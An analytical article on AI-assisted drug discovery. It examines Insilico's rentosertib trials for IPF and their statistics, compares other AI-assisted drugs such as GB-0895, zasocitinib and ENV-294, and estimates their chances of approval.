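Insilico's researchers gave the published structure of TNIK to Chemistry42, the company's molecule-generating software. They set it to design molecules that bond to a particular point in the pocket and reach into a cavity behind it, which varies more between kinases. They then chose candidates that looked new, practical to make and suitable as drugs, and tested them in the laboratory.

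The first rounds produced molecules that bound TNIK tightly but would have made poor drugs. Liver enzymes broke them down too fast, they dissolved badly, and they interfered with enzymes that clear other medicines from the body. The researchers kept modifying the molecules to fix these problems and arrived at rentosertib. According to *AI重构大消费|AI制药，临床验证之年* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, they made and tested fewer than 80 molecules.

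Rentosertib blocked TNIK more strongly than any other kinase in the panel tested, halving its activity at 31 nanomolar. It also blocked some other kinases at concentrations below 1,000 nanomolar, including part of the receptor for TGF-β. Ren and colleagues present this favourably because those kinases also promote fibrosis.

However, it makes the drug a weaker test of whether the AI chose a good target. If rentosertib helps patients, some of the benefit could come from blocking TGF-β signals, which researchers already knew were important in fibrosis. A trial of rentosertib can't separate that benefit from the benefit of blocking TNIK, but a trial of a different TNIK blocker could help.

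### How much time did AI save?

Ren and colleagues report that going from finding the target to nominating a molecule for development took roughly 18 months. Insilico says this stage traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years, so the saving was about 1 to 2.5 years. The first human trial began about 30 months after the project started, according to *AI Meets IPF*.

The later stages have been much slower. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder and chief executive, said that after the early work, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." He told reporters in July that the company identified TNIK at the end of 2019 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico hopes for approval in September 2030. If it meets that date, the whole project will take nearly 11 years instead of about 12 to 13, a saving of roughly 9–19%, which is close to the 11–17% in Daphne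 Koller's essay on drug discovery.

The cost of the early work is less certain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening* estimates about $150,000 for rentosertib, but warns that this figure and the 18 months come from the industry itself and should be treated with caution. 北京商报 puts Insilico's average for the same stage at several million dollars, so the lower figure probably leaves out large expenses such as salaries or software development.

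Zhang Chang, an executive at the Chinese healthcare company 健康通, told the newspaper that drug development is like a marathon in which AI gets more runners to the start faster but can't ensure that they finish. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, accepted that doubts about success rates were reasonable, but argued that AI could still improve those rates by finding better targets and discarding weak molecules before anyone makes them.

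### The trial with 71 patients

Insilico first gave the drug to healthy volunteers, 78 of whom took part in the main Phase 1 trial. The results were good enough for a Phase 2a trial in patients with IPF at 22 sites in China. *Nature Medicine* published that trial's findings in 2025.

Researchers randomly assigned the 71 patients to four groups of nearly equal size: placebo, 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group, and patients kept taking their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

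The trial met its primary endpoint, which was safety. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that adverse events were about as common on placebo as on the drug. The side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium. Only about 53 people took rentosertib, so a side effect that occurs in one patient in 50 had about a one-in-three chance of not appearing. The trial would also have missed problems that take more than 12 weeks to develop.

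The drug became famous for its FVC result, although FVC was not the primary endpoint. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, a difference of 118.7 millilitres. For a patient who can blow out 2.5 litres, that is nearly 5%, which is within the range doctors consider meaningful.

Blood tests gave some support. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that levels of several proteins linked to scarring, including one that helps form collagen, fell in the 60-milligram group, as one would expect if the drug worked as intended.

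The results that patients might notice were less clear. AJMC describes the quality-of-life data as "largely inconclusive". The biotechnology magazine GEN reports that the other two dose groups had no meaningful improvement in their cough scores. One of those groups took the same daily total as the most successful group, 60 milligrams, but split into two doses. Perhaps the drug has to reach a high peak in the blood to work, but with so few patients the difference could easily be luck.

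### Could chance explain the improvement?

Insilico's July announcement gives only the average changes in FVC, without confidence intervals or the number of patients who dropped out. The groups are so small that one patient can noticeably change the average. If one patient in a group of 18 gained 500 millilitres, perhaps because of a bad first measurement, the group's average would rise by about 28 millilitres.

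With 18 people in each group, a difference of 118.7 millilitres is statistically significant at the customary 5% level only if the individual changes have a standard deviation below about 175 millilitres. Standard deviation measures how much the patients' changes vary. Some patients with IPF decline quickly while others stay stable for long periods, and a few fast decliners in the placebo group would make any drug look effective.

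The trial also had three dose groups, so a useless drug had three chances to look better than placebo. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false success and they were independent, at least one would succeed about 14% of the time. This figure is approximate because the comparisons shared a placebo group. Insilico emphasises the dose that did best, but the best of several results is usually partly due to luck.

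Nerandomilast is a useful comparison because it has been through a large trial. AJMC's *Nerandomilast Slows Lung Function Decline in Patients With IPF* (2025) reports that, over a year in a Phase 3 trial with 1,177 patients, those on the higher dose lost 68.8 millilitres less than those on placebo. Rentosertib's apparent benefit is 1.7 times as large after less than a quarter of the time. The 71-patient trial probably overstates rentosertib's effect, though the drug could also be much better than nerandomilast.

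Another IPF drug, bexotegrast, shows that a good 12-week result guarantees little. In Phase 2 it reduced the decline in FVC, with a larger effect at higher doses. Its developer then began a much larger trial, planned for 1,113 patients and 52 weeks. According to ctis.eu, a website that summarises European drug trials, the European part ran from July 2024 to April 2025, so no patient there could have completed the 52 weeks.

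Rentosertib may still work. Lungs with IPF rarely improve, and the blood tests are consistent with the FVC result. Paying for a larger trial was reasonable, but a doctor couldn't responsibly prescribe the drug on this evidence.

A second Phase 2a trial would help show whether the improvement also appears in a separate group of patients outside China. GEN reported that Insilico was enrolling about 60 patients in the United States and expected the main measurements to be complete in February 2026. Insilico didn't mention the trial in its July announcement.

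### The Phase 3 trial

Insilico announced and registered the Phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026, under the number NCT07687459. The table compares it with the earlier trial.

| | Phase 2a | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 71 | 320 planned |
| Location | 22 sites in China | 47 centres in China |
| Treatment | 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day | Once a day |
| Comparison | Placebo | Placebo |
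| Length | 12 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Primary endpoint | Safety | Yearly rate of decline in FVC |

Insilico's announcement doesn't give the Phase 3 dose in milligrams, although 60 mg once a day would be the obvious choice. Patients must be over 40. The most important secondary endpoint is the time until a patient's disease first worsens, which matters more to patients than a change in FVC.

Benaich was right that the trial was recruiting. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September, a month before Benaich's report came out, that the first patient had received a dose. At the end of July, the trial's registry entry had listed it as not yet recruiting, with an estimated start date of 30 August, according to IntuitionLabs. In its headline, Insilico called this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a "Generative AI-Driven Innovative Drug". Whether it was the first depends on how that term is defined,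 because GB-0895 had entered Phase 3 nine months earlier.

Insilico skipped Phase 2b, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Generate:Biomedicines skipped all of Phase 2 for GB-0895, but it had years of evidence from another drug with the same target. Insilico has much less evidence because no other company has a TNIK drug in human trials. Reaching Phase 3 is therefore weak evidence for rentosertib too, and its risk of failure is probably higher than GB-0895's.

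The new trial can test the drug much better than Phase 2a did. If half of the patients take the drug, each group will have about nine times as many people as before. Each group's average would then be about three times as precise, if patients vary as much as they did then. A year is also long enough to tell whether an early improvement lasts.

Even so, 320 patients may not be enough if the drug has only a modest effect. If changes in FVC over a year have a standard deviation of 300 millilitres, a true benefit of 118.7 millilitres would give a statistically significant result in about 94% of such trials. A benefit of 68.8 millilitres, like nerandomilast's, would do so in only about 54%. So even if the result is negative, rentosertib could still work about as well as existing drugs.

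Insilico plans to enrol the last patient by November 2028. That requires about 12 patients a month, or one from each centre every four months, which seems achievable. The last patient would finish treatment in November 2029, only about a month before results are due. The company hopes to apply for approval in March 2030.

All the patients are in China, so regulators elsewhere will probably want more evidence. Citeline mentions a separate Phase 2b/3 trial for the United States.

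### What the FDA has granted

The FDA granted Insilico a Fast Track designation on 29 July 2026 for a different drug, ISM6331, which the company is developing for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. The designation gives a company more frequent contact with the agency and can speed up its review. IntuitionLabs describes it as Insilico's first, so rentosertib had no Fast Track designation at that point.

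Rentosertib has held a different status, orphan drug designation, since February 2023. The FDA gives this designation to drugs for rare diseases. It brings financial benefits, such as tax credits and a period of protection from competitors after approval, but it doesn't mean the FDA thinks the drug works.

In April 2026, Chinese regulators allowed Insilico to begin human trials of an inhaled version of rentosertib, according to 北京商报. Inhaling the drug could deliver more of it to the lungs and less to the liver, but the Phase 3 trial uses the pill.

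### The claim about ageing

Insilico hopes to use the drug for more than IPF. Zhavoronkov calls IPF a "gateway indication", predicts that TNIK could be involved in more than 60 conditions, and ultimately wants to treat ageing itself. In September 2026 the company's researchers published an analysis of blood proteins from 42 patients in the Phase 2a trial. They used six "ageing clocks", models that estimate biological age from such measurements.

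The Korean journalist 유진 (2026) reports in *AI가 만든 폐 질환 신약 복용했더니 '노화'가 늦춰졌다…무슨 일 있었길래?* that the estimated age of patients on rentosertib had fallen by an average of 2.7 to 3.5 years after four weeks, depending on the dose. Some measurements fell by as much as six years. In patients on placebo, the estimates rose or stayed the same.

These figures don't show that the drug slows ageing. A clock that moves by three years in four weeks is probably responding to something that changes quickly, such as inflammation. Rentosertib is supposed to reduce inflammation and scarring, so it would probably change some of the same blood proteins even if it had no effect on ageing. 유진 also notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard ageing clock, and that the change could be a side benefit of healthier lungs.

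The sample is also small, with only 10 or 11 people from each of the four groups if the 42 patients were spread equally among them. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to treat people without lung disease and see whether they stayed healthy longer. The Phase 3 trial can't do that, although Insilico plans to collect blood-protein data from its patients to learn how the drug works and which other diseases it might treat.

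## How many AI-assisted drugs have reached Phase 3, and how have others fared?

From one to at least six AI-assisted drugs have reached Phase 3, depending on how much AI must contribute for a drug to count. Benaich counts two, GB-0895 and rentosertib, which is reasonable if AI must have designed or improved the molecule. A looser definition also includes zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that has succeeded in Phase 3. The loosest definition also includes two old drugs that US regulators approved for new uses in 2022.

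AI-assisted drugs have done better than average in Phase 1 and about as well as other drugs in Phase 2, but the Phase 2 figure comes from only ten drugs. If GB-0895 and rentosertib each have the usual chance of approval for a drug in Phase 3, the chance that at least one is approved is about 77%.

### What counts as an AI-assisted drug?

Nobody keeps an official list of AI-assisted drugs. The FDA's approval records and the US trial registry don't note whether AI helped discover a drug, so every count depends on how its compiler classified the drugs, as IntuitionLabs points out. Some counts cover "AI-enabled" drugs, which can include any use of machine learning, even in planning a trial. "AI-discovered" usually means that AI proposed the target or the molecule.

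IntuitionLabs counts a drug as AI-discovered if its developer credits AI with much of the work in a formal document, such as a press release or scientific paper. This rule is easy to apply, but companies may exaggerate AI's role to attract investors.

The table applies four definitions to six drugs. It leaves out other possible candidates, so the larger totals are minimums.

| What the definition requires | Drugs that qualify | Total |
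|---|---|---|
| AI chose the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib | 1 |
| AI designed or improved the molecule | Rentosertib, GB-0895 | 2 |
| AI or physics simulations were central to designing the molecule | Rentosertib, GB-0895, zasocitinib, zovegalisib | 4 |
| Either kind of software helped at any stage, including finding a new use for an old drug | All four, plus baricitinib and dexmedetomidine | 6 |

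### Zasocitinib and zovegalisib

Zasocitinib has gone further than either of the drugs Benaich mentions. It is a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches of skin. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics found it using software from Schrödinger, and the Japanese drug company Takeda later bought it for $4 billion upfront.

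Schrödinger is best known for physics-based simulations, which use the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule should bind to its target. Chemists can then compare many variants before making any. A machine-learning model instead learns from examples which molecules tend to bind. Zasocitinib therefore counts as AI-assisted only under a broad definition of AI that includes physics simulations.

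AJMC (2026) reports that in the Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib, psoriasis severity fell by at least 90% in 52–61% of patients, and about 25–33% had completely clear skin. Takeda compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu.

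Both drugs target TYK2, so the difference probably comes from the molecules or their doses. The trial is therefore better evidence for computational design than GB-0895's trials, which compare the antibody only with a placebo. Gardner (2026) writes in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that the result could also give Takeda a commercial advantage.

The FDA has begun a priority review of zasocitinib and should decide by mid-March 2027, about 21 months before the first GB-0895 trial is due to finish. Takeda is also running Phase 3 trials of zasocitinib in psoriatic arthritis, so it would count even if only drugs still in Phase 3 were included.

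The same question about simulations applies to zovegalisib, from Relay Therapeutics. It treats breast cancers with a mutation in PI3Kα, an enzyme that helps cells grow. Relay uses its Dynamo platform to study how a protein moves, which can reveal places for a drug to bind that a single picture of the protein would miss.

In an early trial of zovegalisib, patients went a median of 11.0 months before their cancer grew or they died. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of that time was due to the drug. In 2025, Relay began a Phase 3 trial comparing zovegalisib with capivasertib, an approved drug. Patients in both groups also take a hormone therapy. IntuitionLabs' July 2026 table lists zovegalisib less clearly as "Phase 1/pivotal-track". A pivotal trial is one designed to support an application for approval.

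### Old drugs with new uses

Baricitinib was already an approved arthritis pill when the Covid-19 pandemic began. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used AI to search for existing drugs that might stop the virus from entering cells, and proposed baricitinib. They also expected it to reduce the inflammation that makes severe Covid-19 dangerous.

Its maker, Eli Lilly, then ran a Phase 3 trial with 1,525 hospital patients. The drug narrowly missed the primary endpoint, which was whether patients got worse, but 8% of those taking it died within 28 days, compared with 13% on placebo. The FDA approved it for some hospital patients with Covid-19 in May 2022.

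A month earlier the agency had approved a film containing dexmedetomidine, an old sedative, for agitation in people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. BioXcel Therapeutics, which developed the film, says it found this use with AI. BioXcel describes itself as an AI company, so even a count of drugs from AI companies could include the film.

IntuitionLabs reports that no AI-discovered drug has won full FDA approval. The two approvals don't contradict this, because people had designed both molecules long before. Finding a new use for an existing drug can help patients quickly, since doctors already know a good deal about its safety, but it isn't evidence that AI can design a medicine.

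Most readers probably want to know how many drugs designed with AI are in Phase 3, and the right total is therefore two. Benaich reached that total by counting drugs from "AI-first drug discovery companies", regardless of what AI did for each drug. A reader could wrongly conclude from his count that no drug designed largely on computers had yet succeeded in Phase 3.

### ENV-294 and the search through nature

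The third drug Benaich lists, ENV-294, is a daily pill for eczema and asthma from Enveda, a company in Boulder, Colorado. Enveda uses AI models to search for molecules that living things already make, while most AI drug companies use them to design new ones. A plant sample can contain thousands of natural molecules, many of them unknown to science.

Move the Needle's *Enveda’s AI search for new medicines hidden in nature* (2026) and Wu (2026), in *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding*, describe the main steps:

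1. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules in a sample into fragments and measures them. The pattern gives clues about each molecule's structure. For instance, a fragment 18 units lighter than the whole molecule suggests that the molecule has lost water.
2. Enveda's AI model, PRISM, predicts the structure from the pattern. BiopharmaTrend reports that Enveda trained it on over a billion mass spectra.
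3. The system also predicts what the molecules do and ranks them by their potential as drugs.
4. Scientists check the predictions in the laboratory. Chemists then modify the best molecules so that they are safer, easier to make and better at reaching the right part of the body.

Enveda says ENV-294 was derived from chemistry that its platform uncovered, so the drug is probably a modified natural molecule. Enveda did not name the original molecule or its source when it announced the Phase 2 trials in December 2025.

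AI found a promising starting point for ENV-294, but people did much of the later design, and AI may not have chosen the target. Viswa Colluru, Enveda's founder and chief executive, calls the approach "chemistry-first", which suggests the company started with a molecule and then worked out what it did. The drug acts on Rac2, a signalling protein in white blood cells. Colluru describes it as a "molecular glue", a small molecule that changes how proteins behave by making them stick together.

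### What nine patients can show

Enveda's evidence that the drug works comes from nine adults with moderate-to-severe eczema. According to Indian Pharma Post's *Enveda’s experimental oral therapy shows breakthrough results in atopic dermatitis trial* (2026), they took 800 milligrams a day for 28 days, and researchers followed them for another 14 days. Their average score on a standard eczema severity scale had fallen 68% by the end of treatment and 85% two weeks later. Four of the nine ended with clear or almost clear skin, including one whose eczema had not responded to an injected antibody.

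The trial had no placebo group, and all the participants knew they were taking the drug. Eczema comes and goes, and people tend to join trials when it is bad, so some would have improved anyway. Leon Kircik, one of the trial's investigators, highlights the continued improvement after treatment in *First-in-Class Oral ENV-294 Evaluated in Atopic Dermatitis, With Leon Kircik, MD* (2026). That improvement could mean the drug has a lasting effect, but flare-ups subsiding naturally would produce the same pattern.

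The only adverse event was one mild headache. That is encouraging, but a study of nine people can detect only the most common side effects. Kircik also urges caution because the study was small and had no control group.

BenevolentAI's software proposed the target for BEN-2293, an earlier eczema drug applied to the skin. In 2023 the company reported the results of a trial in which 91 adults used the drug or a placebo for 28 days. The drug was safe but missed its endpoints for both itch and inflammation. Within weeks, BenevolentAI announced plans to cut up to 180 jobs.

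### Had ENV-294 entered Phase 2b?

Benaich wrote on 8 October 2026 that ENV-294 "is entering Phase 2b". Enveda had started two smaller Phase 2a trials by December 2025, one in eczema and one in asthma. Both assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo. The company planned to start Phase 2b in 2026, and by April it was aiming for mid-year.

That date seems to have slipped. On 23 September Enveda still planned to start further studies of the drug "in the coming months", according to pharmaphorum's *AI specialists Enveda and Basecamp rake in the cash* (2026). In early October Kircik said a placebo-controlled Phase 2 trial was still enrolling patients and did not expect results soon. This was probably the Phase 2a eczema trial. So "entering" is accurate only if it means Phase 2b was about to begin.

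If Enveda begins Phase 2b soon, it will probably do so before it has the Phase 2a results. The drug's phase would then be a poor guide to how many tests it has passed, as it is for GB-0895 and rentosertib, which each skipped a stage.

A lack of money is unlikely to delay ENV-294, because Enveda raised $311 million in September. The company has two other drugs in human trials, one for obesity and one for inflammatory bowel disease. Neither has yet been shown to help patients.

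### Success rates so far

In 2024 researchers at Boston Consulting Group published the best-known analysis of how AI-discovered drugs do in trials. They found that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in Phase 1 (a success rate of 80–90%) and four of ten succeeded in Phase 2 (about 40%).

A useful comparison is a study of drug trials from 2011 to 2020 by the biotechnology trade association BIO and two partners:

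| Stage | AI-discovered drugs | 95% confidence interval | All drugs, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 29% |

The confidence interval covers the true success rates that fit the results reasonably well. Ten drugs would produce four or more successes about one time in 40 if the true Phase 2 rate were only 12%, and four or fewer about as rarely if it were 74%. AI-discovered drugs could therefore be less than half as likely as other drugs to pass Phase 2, or more than twice as likely. Researchers would need results from about 140 drugs to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 40% from the usual 29%.

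The Phase 1 advantage is too large to be luck alone, since even the bottom of the interval is well above 52%. But AI may not be the only cause. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and models can help chemists avoid molecules that are toxic or that the body absorbs badly. AI companies may also have chosen safer targets or different diseases than the rest of the industry, and a company with only one or two drugs has a strong reason to continue after a mediocre Phase 1 result.

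A higher Phase 1 success rate would be valuable even if the Phase 2 rate stayed the same. Of 100 ordinary drugs that enter human trials, about 15 pass both phases. With the AI-discovered drugs' Phase 1 rate and the ordinary Phase 2 rate, about 25 would pass both. However, about 62 drugs would fail in Phase 2 instead of 37, and a failure in Phase 2 costs more than one in Phase 1 because the trials are larger.

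Insilico's 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on rentosertib acknowledged "similar levels of phase 2 trial failure" among AI-discovered and other drugs, even though the company has reason to present AI-discovered drugs favourably. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, also warns that their advantage in Phase 1 may not last.

A newer count, presented at a 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, covers 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. By 1 December 2025, 60 of them had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. The count includes completed trials whether their results were good or bad, and many of the other drugs hadn't reached the end of Phase 2 yet, so eight out of 117 isn't a success rate.

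The new total of eight is also lower than the ten drugs that Boston Consulting Group had counted by 2024. The number of completed trials can't fall, so the researchers must have used different definitions or lists. Comparing the counts therefore doesn't reveal whether Phase 2 results have improved since 2024. Another tracker counted over 173 AI-designed drugs in human trials in early 2026.

In the newer count, the typical company took 6.5 years from its founding to its first Phase 1 trial. Rentosertib took about 30 months from the start of its project to Phase 1, but Insilico already had its software when the project began. Comparisons that count only from the start of a single drug's project leave out the time a company spends building its models and laboratory.

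### Why companies dropped drugs

Four recent cases show how different the reasons can be. All but the date for VRG50635 refer to the company's decision to stop.

| Drug | Developer | Disease | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REC-994 | Recursion | Cerebral cavernous malformation, clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain | May 2025 | Longer follow-up did not confirm an early benefit |
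| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Leukaemia | August 2025 | Two patients died from effects of the treatment |
| EXS4318 | Exscientia, then Bristol Myers Squibb | Immune diseases | October 2025 | Bristol Myers Squibb was cutting costs |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement | Failed by July 2026 | The drug missed its main efficacy endpoint |

REC-994 is the most relevant comparison for rentosertib. In its Phase 2 trial, the abnormal vessels shrank in 50% of patients on the higher dose, compared with 28% on placebo. Like rentosertib's improvement in lung capacity, this was a promising result from a small trial whose main purpose was to test safety. When Recursion followed the patients for longer, the benefit didn't hold up.

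VRG50635 fits Daphne Koller's argument that drugs fail because they act on the wrong target. Verge found the drug through an AI platform and judged whether it was working by measuring a protein released by damaged nerve cells. The protein's level should have fallen, but it rose. Verge has since moved away from developing its own drugs and now offers its platform to partners.

Like zasocitinib, SGR-2921 is a borderline case of AI because Schrödinger relies heavily on physics simulations. Schrödinger's software contributed to both zasocitinib, a pill that beat an approved competitor, and SGR-2921, which killed two patients, so judging the method by its best result would be misleading.

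Bristol Myers Squibb dropped EXS4318 during a $1.5 billion cost-cutting programme, so the decision is weak evidence for or against AI. Companies sometimes blame costs when they have also lost confidence in a drug, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. Counting every dropped drug as a scientific failure would make AI look worse than it is, but excluding all commercial decisions could make it look better than it is.

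Other drugs are still progressing. Recursion's REC-4881 treats an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps. Among 12 patients, the total amount of polyps fell by a median of 43% after 13 weeks. IAM1363, from Iambic Therapeutics, shrank tumours substantially in five of 18 patients (28%) with cancers driven by the protein HER2. Both groups were small, and neither result came from a comparison with placebo.

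Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun out of Google DeepMind, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but as of July it had not announced a drug in human trials. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, first expected trials to begin by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026.

### The odds for GB-0895 and rentosertib

In BIO's study, 57.8% of drugs in Phase 3 went on to an application for approval, and US regulators approved 90.6% of applications. Multiplying the two gives a drug in Phase 3 a 52% chance of approval.

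If GB-0895 and rentosertib each have a 52% chance of approval and their outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.48 × 0.48, or about 23%. That leaves about a 77% chance that at least one is approved, including about a 27% chance that both are.

It is fairly accurate to treat the two drugs' outcomes as independent, because the drugs treat different diseases, act on different targets and belong to different companies. But both companies skipped a stage of testing, and a poor market for biotech shares could leave both short of money. Both drugs are also affected by uncertainty about how well AI-assisted drugs perform in Phase 3. Suppose it is equally likely that both drugs have a 35% chance of approval or that both have a 70% chance. The average is still about 52%, but the chance of at least one approval falls to 74%, because the drugs are now more likely to succeed or fail together.

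The assumption that the drugs have equal odds of success is harder to defend. GB-0895 has a proven target, so its chance is probably above average, while rentosertib's is probably below. IntuitionLabs reports that the 95% confidence interval for the average gain in lung capacity on rentosertib's best dose ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres. An interval this wide suggests the difference from placebo was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

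Of the patients on that dose, 67% completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking the approved drug nintedanib. If many patients also stop treatment in Phase 3, the results will be harder to interpret, and doctors may hesitate to prescribe the drug even if it works.

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. The 15% in the last row is BIO's rate for an ordinary drug just entering Phase 2. That may be a fairer comparison for rentosertib, because rentosertib skipped Phase 2b. The 65% and 30% are rough guesses.

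| Assumption | GB-0895 | Rentosertib | At least one approved | Both approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual odds, independent | 52% | 52% | 77% | 27% |
| Usual odds on average, but linked | 52% | 52% | 74% | 31% |
| GB-0895 above average, rentosertib below | 65% | 30% | 76% | 20% |
| Rentosertib like a drug entering Phase 2 | 52% | 15% | 60% | 8% |

BIO's rates are for approvals in the United States, so they apply only loosely to rentosertib, whose Phase 3 trial is entirely in China. Even so, at least one approval is more likely than not in every row. In the two rows where the two drugs have different odds, most of that chance comes from GB-0895, the drug to which AI contributed less.
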